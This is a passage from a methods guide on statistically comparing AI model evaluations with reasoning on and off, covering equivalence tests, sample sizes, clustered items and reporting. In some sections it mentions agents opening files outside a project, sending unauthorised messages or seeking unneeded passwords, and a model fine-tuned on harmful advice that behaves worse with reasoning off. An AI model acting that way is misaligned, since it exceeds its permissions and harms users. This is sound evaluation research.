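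The average rerun rate is 18 per cent, which leaves 10 of the 28 points for the second term. The square root of 0.10 is about 0.32, so reasoning typically moved the chance of a right answer by around 32 points, up on some questions and down on others. If both rerun rates had been 28 per cent, the flips would have been no evidence that reasoning affected any question. The estimate is rough because each flip rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

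Setting the sampling temperature to zero would make most reruns agree, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. It changes the model's behaviour, and a question the model would get right 60 per cent of the time may become one it always gets right.

### How many questions the test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed to show equivalence is approximately

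*n* = *p* × ((1.645 + 1.282) / *m*)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate of each one-sided test. The 1.282 gives the test 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if it is true. With a flip rate of 0.28 and a margin of 0.03, the required sample is about 2,700 questions.

Singh's version of the formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would give about 1,920 questions, too few for 80 per cent power. When the true difference is zero, the chance of passing both tests with 1,920 questions is only about 60 per cent, because the estimate can be too high for one test or too low for the other. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives a way to calculate the power of the two tests together.

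The requirement rises steeply if the margin is narrower or the true difference is not quite zero. These figures all assume a flip rate of 28 per cent.

| Margin | True difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 960 |
| 3 points | 0 | 2,700 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 4,300 |
| 3 points | 2 points | 17,300 |
| 1 point | 0 | 24,000 |

A tester can estimate the flip rate in a small pilot before running the full test. Measuring an interaction, such as the extra gain from reasoning when a model is told to expect a reader, takes more questions than measuring a single gain, because the standard error is about 1.4 times as large if the two gains being compared vary independently.

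Sampling each question several times also reduces the number of questions needed. In the example, the rerun rates contribute 0.18 to the variance of the item scores, and real shifts between conditions contribute the other 0.10. With *k* samples per question in each condition, the variance falls to 0.10 + 0.18/*k*, following Miller's general formula. Five samples would reduce the requirement from 2,700 questions to about 1,300, but would take 13,000 runs instead of about 5,300. That is worthwhile only if good questions are scarcer than computing time. More samples can't reduce the requirement below about 950 questions, because reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others.

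### Related questions and repeated tests

If a model answers each of 400 questions five times, the 2,000 answers are not independent observations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, warns that treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. The tester should average the answers to each question and then compare the averages.

Items can also be related to each other. If the 400 items were 80 questions in five wordings each, a change that affected one wording would often affect the others. If the scores for different wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + (4 × 0.2) = 1.8 times as large, and the 95 per cent interval would widen to about −5 to 9 points. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages tripled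 the standard error. A common solution, which Kaplan used, is to draw whole groups of related items at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the result varies.

Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. If reasoning has no effect on any of ten separate tasks, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. Holm's correction addresses this by ordering the *p*-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. With ten tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. The count must include every comparison the tester ran, even those left out of the report. When Kou and colleagues applied this correction within each family of models in their larger set, 47 of 48 shifts on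 "some" and "or" remained significant.

A claim that reasoning makes no important difference on any of the ten tasks requires all ten equivalence tests to pass. If each test has 80 per cent power and the tasks are independent, the chance that all ten pass is only about 11 per cent, even when the claim is true. A tester who wants to make this claim needs much higher power on each task.

### What to measure besides accuracy

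On tasks with no correct answer, the tester can measure the share of runs in which the model chooses each option and apply the same paired calculation to any of these shares.

Refusals and runs that end without an answer each need their own count. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question to Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning on. The model's answers about seeking resources barely differed from those it gave after 100 correct exchanges. But it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, whereas it answered all of them after the correct exchanges. A tester who scored only the completed answers would have missed this change.

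For an agent, the tester can count logged actions such as opening a file outside the project or sending a message without permission. The tester should define these actions before reading the logs, because long logs nearly always contain some difference that looks meaningful.

Length and time are harder to average because a few very long runs can dominate the mean. Russo and colleagues compared geometric means of response times, which give extreme values less weight. Time also depends on how busy the server is, so the number of tokens is usually a better measure for a model. Reasoning always adds tokens, so the useful comparisons are between final answer lengths with reasoning off and on, and between trace lengths with and without a notice about monitoring.

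### Rare harmful actions

A 3-point margin is useless for an action that a model takes once in a thousand runs, because even a twentyfold increase, to 2 per cent, would fall within the margin. If the true rate is one in a thousand, 400 runs have a 67 per cent chance of containing no example. Seeing none rules out only rates above about 0.75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The table shows how many independent runs per condition a tester would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase.

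| Increase in the rate | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | 4,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

The middle row is Kaplan's example. He adds that real requirements are larger because replies to the same question are related. A tester who collects thousands of replies to eight questions still has only eight independent questions.

Studying situations in which the harmful action is more common may be more practical, though the result may not apply to ordinary use. The tester can also record earlier steps, such as searching for a password that the task does not require. These steps are more frequent, but the tester would need evidence that they tend to lead to the harmful action.

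### What to report

The report for the example might contain the following, assuming the tester had also done the reruns.

| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, server or provider, and dates of the runs |
| Conditions | Full prompts, method of switching reasoning off, temperature and token limit |
| Questions | Source, number, groups of related questions, and any the tester dropped |
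| Plan | Main outcome, margin of 3 points and the reason for it, and every comparison the tester intended to make |
| Scoring | Rule for reading the answer, and treatment of refusals and unfinished runs |
| Result | 70% and 72%; difference of 2.0 points; 95% interval −3.2 to 7.2; 60 answers became right and 52 wrong |
| Reruns | Flip rates of 20% with reasoning off and 16% with it on |
| Conclusion | Neither a difference nor equivalence within 3 points; about 2,700 questions needed |

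The scoring rule can change a result more than the effect under study does. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's output on a set of mathematics problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. The treatment of unfinished replies can also affect the result. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. He later found signs that this had hidden part of the change he was trying to measure.

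A finding of equivalence also applies only to the reasoning setting tested. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on only correct advice. With reasoning on, the two copies scored within 3 points of each other on the questions about seeking resources. With reasoning off, the copy trained on mostly harmful advice gave acceptable answers 30 points less often than the other.

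The tester should publish every reply with its question number and condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 items in each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so it had to test equivalence using the averages of only three runs. With linked replies, another tester can repeat the paired analysis, apply a different margin or correct a scoring mistake without running the model again.
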